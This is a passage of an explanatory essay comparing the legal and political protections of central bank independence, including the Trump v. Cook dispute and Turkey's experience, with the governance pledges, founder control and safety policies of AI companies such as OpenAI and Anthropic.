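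The vote was close, but the dissenters disagreed with one another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Thomas would either have avoided the constitutional question or struck the protection down. Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, objected to settling so much on an undeveloped record. Amy Coney Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the case and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. A future Court could therefore narrow the exception without Thomas, Alito or Barrett contradicting what they wrote in 2026.

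The chair may be less protected than the other governors. In a footnote, Roberts repeated the old rule that a term of office does not by itself protect an official from dismissal. A President who demoted a chair to ordinary governor could cite that rule.

### The case for presidential control

The economist Alexander Salter and others think presidential control of the Fed is constitutionally proper. The Constitution vests the executive power in the President, whom voters elect. On this view, Fed governors do executive work because they carry out statutes passed by Congress, so someone whom voters can remove should be able to remove them. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the FTC ruling on the ground that a President of either party may dismiss those who exercise executive authority. Thomas reads "for cause" as requiring only that the President give a cause, and he thought the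 allegations against Cook sufficient.

This argument is strong when applied to the Fed's supervision of banks, which looks much like the work of agencies that lost their protection in *Slaughter*. Menand criticizes *Slaughter*, but his doubts about the historical comparison also help the argument's supporters. The argument is about who has the right to decide, so one could accept it without thinking that monetary policy would improve. If a President could replace the governors at will, a promise of low inflation would depend on the President's own reputation, just as it depends on the government's reputation in the worked example before any delegation. Its supporters can reply that some elected leaders, such as Thatcher, brought inflation down, and that voters can punish those who do not.

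Trump's own lawyers did not make this argument about the Fed. They accepted that the Fed's protection was constitutional even while they persuaded the Court to abolish the FTC's. They may have feared the markets' reaction or thought they could not win. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, told the Associated Press that the Fed is still more exposed now because it has become the only agency of its kind, and that its independence "is not as robust as it was prior to these decisions" (Rugaber 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*).

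### The committee of inquiry

On the day of the ruling, Trump promised to act against Cook immediately. On 7 October he set up a committee of inquiry to recommend whether there was cause to remove her. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, Andrea Lucas, the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Keith Sonderling, the acting director of the Office of Government Ethics. Roberts had cited President Taft's "committee of inquiry" as an example of more procedure than the law requires. The White House seems to have borrowed the name, perhaps hoping to make it harder for judges to object.

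The committee planned a closed hearing for 5 November. Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased" because Hassett had already said there was cause to fire her. The UnPopulist, a newsletter critical of Trump, reports that he described Cook to journalists as "an automatic no vote" on lowering rates. That remark could matter in court because it suggests he wants a more agreeable replacement. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, called the arrangement a "kangaroo court".

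Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports that the White House moved the hearing to 14 December. On 17 November Cook's lawyer released a letter refusing to take part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), officials had warned her that the committee might draw adverse inferences if she stayed away. The refusal is risky for Cook because the Court required only a chance to respond, and the government will say that she turned one down. Her side will answer that a hearing before people who have already decided is no real chance. If Trump dismisses her again, judges will probably have to rule on what counts as cause, a question the Supreme Court avoided in June.

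The Fed has not done what Trump wanted. It raised its rate in September 2026 under Warsh, the chair he had chosen. The Fed similarly disappointed Truman after he appointed Martin in 1951. Trump said he did not blame Warsh, but thought Warsh should have voted against the rise. In October the committee left the rate between 3.75 and 4 per cent by ten votes to two, with Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, voting for an increase. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German investor website, put the ten-year Treasury yield at about 4.97 per cent on 23 November and reported an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that Trump had roughly a 25 per cent chance of removing Cook.

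That yield is about three-quarters of a point higher than in January, but the attack on Cook is only one possible reason. The Fed had raised rates, the war in Iran had pushed up energy prices, and heavy investment in artificial intelligence was adding to demand. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that markets expected another increase on 9 December. It also reports that Warsh's published calendars omit phone calls that Trump has disclosed, whereas Powell had released statements on several of his meetings with Trump. Anyone who counts contacts from the Fed's calendars, as researchers did for Trump's first term, will now miss some.

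### Which restraint gave way first

In both countries, conventions broke down first. In his first term, Trump ended the White House's practice of not commenting on interest rates. If the mortgage allegations against a Federal Reserve governor were a pretext, in August 2025 he also broke the much older rule against dismissing governors over policy. Erdoğan had publicly criticised the central bank for years before 2018. Neither man could easily have taken the later steps if audiences had treated his first remarks as a scandal.

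The law protected the central bank less in Turkey than in the United States. Erdoğan changed it by decree within weeks of his election because he needed nobody else's agreement. Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the 2018 decree-law, including the removal of the governor's fixed term, because such changes required an Act of Parliament. But it published that decision in June 2024, almost six years and five new governors later, and gave parliament a year to legislate. An American judge protected Cook fifteen days after Trump dismissed her. Both outcomes fit Keefer and Stasavage's finding that central bank laws work better where several players can block a change. But the American protection depended on five votes in June 2026, and Congress can still remove it.

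Reputation was not a dependable restraint in either country. Investors in Turkey punished Erdoğan quickly and severely, but after 2018 he did not give way until the reserves had run out. In the United States the market reaction was small, apart from brief scares in April and July 2025 that Trump would fire Powell. Investors probably stayed calm partly because they expected the courts and the Senate to stop Trump. If so, the bond market is a weaker separate safeguard than it looks, because investors react little to an attack they expect others to block.

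In Washington, the political restraint on attacks against the Federal Reserve came mainly from the Senate, where Tillis's threat had more effect than any public protest. Voters also mattered, though mostly because of prices. Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, which The Straits Times attributes to the cost of living. That loss matters for the Fed because any successor to Cook would need the Senate's consent. In Turkey, voters re-elected Erdoğan when inflation was about 40 per cent, then punished his party at the polls ten months later, after he had allowed the central bank to raise rates.

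## AI companies' governance pledges, founder control and who can undo them

President Trump could not simply dismiss Lisa Cook, because Congress had written a rule that he could not change alone. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly write their own rules. A governance pledge is a company's promise about who controls it or how it will handle dangerous models, and the people who made the pledge can often withdraw it.

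### What companies pledge, and who can change it

The most formal pledges concern control, such as a charter provision that lets a body other than the company's investors elect some of the directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both incorporated in Delaware, where the board must propose a charter change before shareholders can approve it by a majority of the votes. A class of shares normally gets a separate vote on any change that would harm its special rights. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Giving up that status used to take two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough.

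Published safety policies are easier to change. In them, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will put in place first. Shareholders do not vote on them. Anthropic's policy has required the board's approval, and OpenAI's management applies its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, subject to the board's veto. Both companies have rewritten theirs more than once. Since 2026 California has required large developers to publish such a policy and explain any material changes, but each company still decides what its policy contains.

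A leader can withdraw a public promise without a vote. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He could abandon that promise in another speech, and it would not bind a successor. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* notes that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

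Only a control structure takes a decision away from the people who run the company, so it is the closest equivalent to a central bank law.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's control structure looked strong in 2023. The organization began as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital, the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors did not elect the directors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

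On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to remove him, and no court or shareholder meeting overturned the decision. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, other investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Four days after the vote OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still dispute the reasons for the dismissal, although an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

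The directors could not use their power without destroying what they were supposed to protect. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a nonprofit with hardly any researchers, and the work would have continued in a company without such a board. In the earlier example, a government that overrides its central bank is itself harmed, whereas at OpenAI the harm fell on the people who tried to restrain the chief executive.

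Support from others decided the outcome, as it had in Germany. In 1956 newspapers and two senior ministers sided with the central bank against Adenauer, while in 2023 nearly everyone who could hurt either OpenAI's board or Altman sided with Altman. Many of them had money at stake, since employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board also gave potential supporters little information that week beyond a short statement, whereas in 1951 Marriner Eccles had given newspapers the Fed's own record of its meeting with Truman.

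The episode may show only that this board timed its decision badly and explained it even worse. Directors with evidence of a dangerous release might have kept the support of much of the staff. But their main sanction would still have been dismissal, which is a blunt one. A central bank can resist a government without anyone having to resign, by setting interest rates a quarter of a percentage point away from what the government wants.

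### Safety teams as independent agencies

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) that OpenAI's crisis showed a watchful board is not enough. He reported that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the old board's departure. He proposed protecting safety teams inside AI companies the way American law protects independent agencies.

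He applied the idea to OpenAI as it was then organised. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the framework protected no one from dismissal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it learned about risks from his appointees. If the group decided that a danger the testers had found was not a real problem, it could recommend doing nothing.

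Caputo wanted the board to ratify appointments, protect the members from removal, and set aside money for their work that did not depend on the company's growth. The Fed has a version of each protection, including income from its own government securities that does not depend on Congress. Caputo accepted that protected teams would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go into useful products. He also thought government regulation would remain necessary and would serve the public better.

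A safety team's protection would be weaker than an agency's because it would be in a board resolution or an employment contract, and a board under pressure could amend the resolution or pay off the contract. A governor's protection is in a statute, which only Congress can change. American courts usually award money to a wrongly dismissed employee, whereas Cook stayed in her post while her case continued. Caputo also cited the Federal Trade Commission as a model beside the Fed, but the Supreme Court removed its commissioners' protection in June 2026, after he wrote. His proposal could still help with routine decisions, because testers who do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs can report bad results more freely.

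Anthropic has encouraged the comparison with the Fed. In June 2026 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board. In Anthropic's announcement, Bernanke said that AI's potential would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, described Bernanke's expertise, independence and judgement at the Fed as the standard the trust looks for in trustees.

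### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the arrangement insulates them from any financial interest in the company. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two and eventually three.

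On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. The filing describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
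| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F, a single share | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | None |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of seven | None |
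| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The new Class F share carries more than half of the general vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the revised prospectus that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can direct it. Together the founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if three remained, two could direct it.

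The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the Class F share in effect elects the other three, so the founders' side can win a vote by persuading one of the trust's directors. A vacancy in one of the trust's seats removes its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in early October that one of those seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

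The trustees can remove a director they elected, while a President can remove a Fed governor only for cause. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they elected, who would then have to outvote the other directors and make management comply.

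Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced about 980 million Class A shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) also reports. The founders and largest holders agreed not to sell for up to a year, and most other holders for up to 180 days, though ordinary employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings immediately. The new investors bought a share of the profits but almost no control. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

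### Who could end the trust

Anthropic regarded its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an experiment, and in 2023 the trust included a "failsafe" that allowed a supermajority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the terms and had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A later update to the post welcomed the timetable for the trust's board seats but kept the concern about investors.

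Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) reports that, under an older charter, changing the trust took either 85 per cent of the voting power or an alternative vote that involved 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock. A language model checks the entries in *Source Check*, so these figures need some caution.

By contrast, in loops's reading, the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no clause that let other shareholders overrule the trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any way of ending the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might oblige the trustees to elect particular directors. In the post, loops urged Anthropic to release both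 documents.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. The prospectus's cover page is consistent with this. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, but these do not include electing the trust's directors, so the founders cannot replace those directors on their own. Employees receive stock that votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". This stock has no economic value and no general vote, so it would have little purpose unless some decisions needed the employees' consent, and ending the trust is an obvious candidate.

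The prospectus also provides for ending the Class T share to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that the founders and employees can act together, but the strength of the protection depends on details that his summary leaves out. A rule requiring the consent of two-thirds of all employees, after months of notice to the trustees, would be a much more serious obstacle than one requiring a bare majority of those who voted, with no notice.

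If his reading is correct, the power to end the trust has moved from investors to founders and staff, and the staff are the veto player that matters. They are a safeguard only if they want something different from the founders. Anthropic's employees own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 partly over safety disagreements, and the company has attracted many people with the same concerns. It is hard to predict how these employees would vote, and the likely outcome may change as the company hires.

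### The trust beside the Fed

| | Federal Reserve Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The President nominates governors and the Senate confirms them | The trustees choose new trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Term and removal | 14 years; the President may remove a governor for cause, and courts can review the reason | One-year terms, as Anthropic described them in 2023, with the trustees voting on who serves |
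| Funding | Interest on the Fed's own securities | Trustees receive pay for their time and hold no Anthropic equity |
| What it controls | Together with regional bank presidents, the short-term interest rate | Four of seven seats on Anthropic's board; it also gives advice and gets notice of some major decisions |
| Publication | A statement with each member's vote after every rate meeting, and minutes three weeks later | No public duty to report its votes or discussions |
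| Who can abolish it | Congress, by an ordinary statute | Probably the founders and employees together, on terms that matter a great deal |

The trustees' role is closer to that of the President and the Senate, who choose the Fed's governors, than to that of the governors. The Fed decides on interest rates eight times a year, and commercial banks respond the same day. The trustees may go years without making a decision that anyone outside the company notices, which leaves outsiders with little evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

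Trustees also leave much sooner than governors. Of the five Anthropic named in 2023, only Shah was still there in October 2026. The others by then were Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the governance structure. Trustees have less security than a governor because they need their colleagues' votes every year, although those colleagues are at least not the people the trust oversees.

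Rogoff's conservative banker helped only because he disliked inflation more than the government did, which suggests another weakness in Anthropic's trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which removes one motive for haste, but they will restrain Anthropic only if they also care more about safety than the founders do, or see dangers that the founders miss. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The four trustees have distinguished records in health, security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. They also depend on the company for much of what they know. Some critics have suggested that the trust employ its own expert, whom Anthropic could not dismiss.

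### Companies with a controlling founder

Some AI companies have no body like the trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, and the listing of SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, concentrated power in Elon Musk, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes. At such a company a safety policy lasts only as long as the founder wants it to, though he can also keep an expensive promise that ordinary shareholders would have forced the company to drop. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised them at annual meetings. Investors have mostly accepted founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class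 of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

### Guardians who go their own way

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) examine the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. The risk in the title is that people given power to protect one purpose may later interpret it in ways nobody expected at the time. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and within a year its board was suing Unilever. "The world's going to change," Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026), and he said this was what had happened at Ben & Jerry's.

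Most critics of Anthropic's trust fear that it is too weak, but this danger comes from a trust strong enough to act. Tucker's answer to the same worry about central banks is to delegate only an objective that the public can monitor. That works for an inflation target, but Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and no monthly statistic shows whether the company is achieving it. Experts interviewed by Boston 25 News thought the filings left Anthropic wide discretion over how to measure its success. That vagueness would make it hard to prove either that the trustees had exceeded their task or that the founders had abandoned theirs.

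Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, writes in a passage quoted by Caputo that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to isolate governance "from the pressures of profit maximization" and to limit the chief executive's power. He doubted that they would succeed. According to Caputo, he reasoned that internal safety bodies will be swept away unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. He returned to the subject in November 2026 on a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026), which discusses what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. The Class F share helps isolate governance from profit pressure by making outside investors nearly powerless, but it works against limiting the chief executive's power, because two of the seven people who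 direct it are the chief executive and his sister, the company's president.

### Can the founders untie themselves?

If four founders can direct most of the votes, and can end the trust with the employees' help, it looks like they can revoke their own commitment. McCallum made the same objection to central bank independence.

Defenders can answer that legislatures can also repeal their own central bank laws, and that such laws have lasted for decades where a government would lose more than it gained by repealing them. The founders' ability to end the trust therefore proves little unless we also know what they would gain and lose by ending it.

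The founders' possible gain is large. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, which it can pay for only if it grows quickly. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces what they would spend on themselves, but donors who believe in their causes also want more to give. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5 per cent of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, so the company's charitable work also benefits from growth.

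One defence of founder control is that it protects the pledge from investors. Under the 2023 terms, shareholders who wanted faster releases could have changed the trust if enough of them agreed. Now Class A holders cannot outvote the founders on general matters, and partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for the platform, but his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders obliged them to accept it. Anthropic's directors could weigh its public purpose against such an offer, and the founders' votes make a hostile takeover practically impossible.

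This defence is sound in that a breach of the pledge would probably need the founders' consent, and a public shareholder campaign would not be enough. But it does not stop the founders themselves from being tempted to break the pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion article, argues that the seven are likely to keep siding with Amodei, and cites former employees who say colleagues found it hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk. If the article is right, the seven founders amount to a single veto player. They may agree because they share a sincere concern about safety, in which case the pledge is secure while they hold that view. But they may also agree that a safety rule has become dispensable when a less careful rival is ahead.

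A political party that expects to lose office has reason not to leave its rival a captured central bank. The seven founders also lack this reason for restraint, because they do not expect to hand the company to an opposing group and get it back four years later. KSL reports that the board will be divided into three groups with staggered three-year terms when the founders' share eventually lapses, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

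### Votes, elections, opponents and judges

A government that wants to repeal a central bank law must introduce a bill, debate it and win a recorded vote. Anthropic's listing has made changes to its governance somewhat more public, since a listed company must disclose changes to its charter and its board within days. Before the listing, the agreements that governed the trust were private. Directors still vote in private on whether to loosen a safety policy, and outsiders may see only the new text.

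The people AI affects do not elect the people who control it. By contrast, Turkish voters punished Erdoğan's party in March 2024, and American voters took Congress from the Republicans in 2026. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and most people who might suffer from a dangerous model own no shares. Staff have more influence because the company needs them, but they may use it to defend the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did.

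A parliament also has an opposition that gains by exposing the government's broken promises. In 1997 the Social Democrats had a motion against Theo Waigel ready within days. A rival AI company might enjoy Anthropic's embarrassment, but it may also want to relax its own rules, and Anthropic's retreat would give it an excuse.

Courts also protect these pledges less than they protect central bank independence. Cook could rely on a statute that a judge could apply. At a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the stock, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue directors for failing to balance the public purpose against profit. A court will usually uphold an informed, disinterested decision unless it was wholly unreasonable. Anthropic's trustees could probably sue to defend the rights attached to their own share, but a member of the public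 could not sue on the ground that Anthropic had been reckless.

OpenAI now has something closer to an outside veto player. In October 2025, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. To change those agreements, OpenAI would have to ask these elected officials, who do not own its shares. Fried told Fortune that the attorneys general require the Foundation to focus on safety and security and that the Foundation keeps a veto on those issues, so he attached little importance to OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement. But he said it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it difficult to list its shares at a good price.

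## Whether reputation and political cost can hold AI companies to their pledges

Apart from the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's agreements, hardly anyone outside an AI company can compel it to keep a safety pledge. The prospect of losing customers, staff, investors or political goodwill therefore has to deter breaches. The prospect of reputational and political damage restrained governments from inflating when they had little to gain from it, the public found out within months, and the ministers responsible were still in office when the penalty came.

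### A company can lose customers by keeping its word

When the Fed raises interest rates to control inflation, Americans keep using dollars because no competing central bank offers them dollars on easier terms. People abandon a currency when its central bank lets inflation rise, as Turkish savers did in 2021, so competition between currencies rewards the bank that keeps its word. Competition between AI companies can penalize a company for keeping its pledge. If Anthropic holds a model back for six months to finish its safety tests and OpenAI does not, a firm that uses Claude can move its work to OpenAI's better model.

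Anthropic has a lot of business to lose. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from just over 950 a year earlier (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

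Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. During a six-month pause, customers would keep using the older models until a competitor offered better ones, so Anthropic would not lose four-fifths of its sales. But a competitor probably would offer better ones, since the same article puts freely downloadable models only about four months behind the best paid ones. Yeni Şafak also reports a warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions.

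Anthropic has also committed to large payments for computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its future computing and infrastructure leases at $417 billion, which it must pay however its business goes. The Tech Portal reports that the amended prospectus lists a wider total of about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within twelve months. That $69.8 billion is roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion that quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million.

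Anthropic could still afford a short pause. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing brought in about $79 billion more. A pause would threaten its position among the leading companies long before it threatened its solvency. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Under its safety policy, the strictest precautions apply at that stage, so a pause then would matter most and also do the most damage to its business.

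Keeping a promise can attract customers too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. People could understand that promise from a headline and see that the company was losing government business over it. Customers would find it much harder to admire a decision to spend another two months testing a model, and may notice only that the new version is late.

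A company also bears only part of the harm that breaking its pledge might do. In the worked example, the government's loss was the same as society's, because it has to govern the people who suffer the inflation. The people harmed by a misused AI model may not be customers or shareholders of the company that built it. AI companies also share a reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving anybody's advanced model could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If the public blames the whole industry, a careful company suffers for a careless one's mistake and so has less reason to be careful.

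### Nobody publishes a monthly figure for safety

In most countries a statistics office, not the central bank, publishes inflation every month, and anyone can compare the figure with the target. A safety pledge usually concerns what happens inside the company, such as how long staff tested a model or who could copy it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders would seldom know that one of those calls had been close, even if they disagreed with it.

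The most careful attempt to measure whether AI companies keep their pledges covers an earlier set. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what each indicator describes.

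The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

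These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from compliance. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a firm with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cut-off date. Some signatories mostly do not develop models and had little to protect. The method could also overstate a company's compliance, because Wang and colleagues left out press reports and leaks. A firm could score well based on its own website even if a newspaper had reported that it broke a commitment. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor them, and recommend that future pledges be precise, suited to the type of company making them, and publicly verifiable.

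In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published an *AI Safety Index* that graded eight companies by outside experts' judgment instead of a checklist of published evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or worse. No company got more than a D on its plans for keeping very capable systems under control. The experts graded general practice rather than whether each firm had kept its promises, so the index cannot fill the gap that Wang's team found.

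Anthropic has since made itself somewhat easier to observe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to publishing a redacted report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it aims to have credible outsiders review these reports. It will also publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals. Outside review is more useful than self-grading, because a company that grades itself is like a central bank that compiles its own inflation figures.

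### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The same document ended the best-known pledge in the industry. In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay releasing a model whenever its models' abilities outpaced the safety measures it had specified for them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, does not include it.

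The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are far more demanding, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes the safety goals it sets for itself as "not hard commitments". It also makes some conditional promises to stay in line with the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

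Anthropic's stated reason is that safety depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member, according to Semafor, contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Lastra used the same image to explain why governments bind themselves to independent central banks, but Ulysses, unlike Anthropic, had no competitors to consider.

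If Anthropic is right about the race, pausing alone could do harm, and dropping the pledge would resemble the override that Lohmann wanted to allow in a disaster. But the company conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge before keeping it had caused the company any loss. Dropping it then also did the least damage to its reputation, because nobody could point to a particular model that the old rule would have stopped.

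OpenAI had already taken a similar step. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The duty to announce the change is valuable, and resembles the rule that Canada's finance minister must make public any written directive to the central bank.

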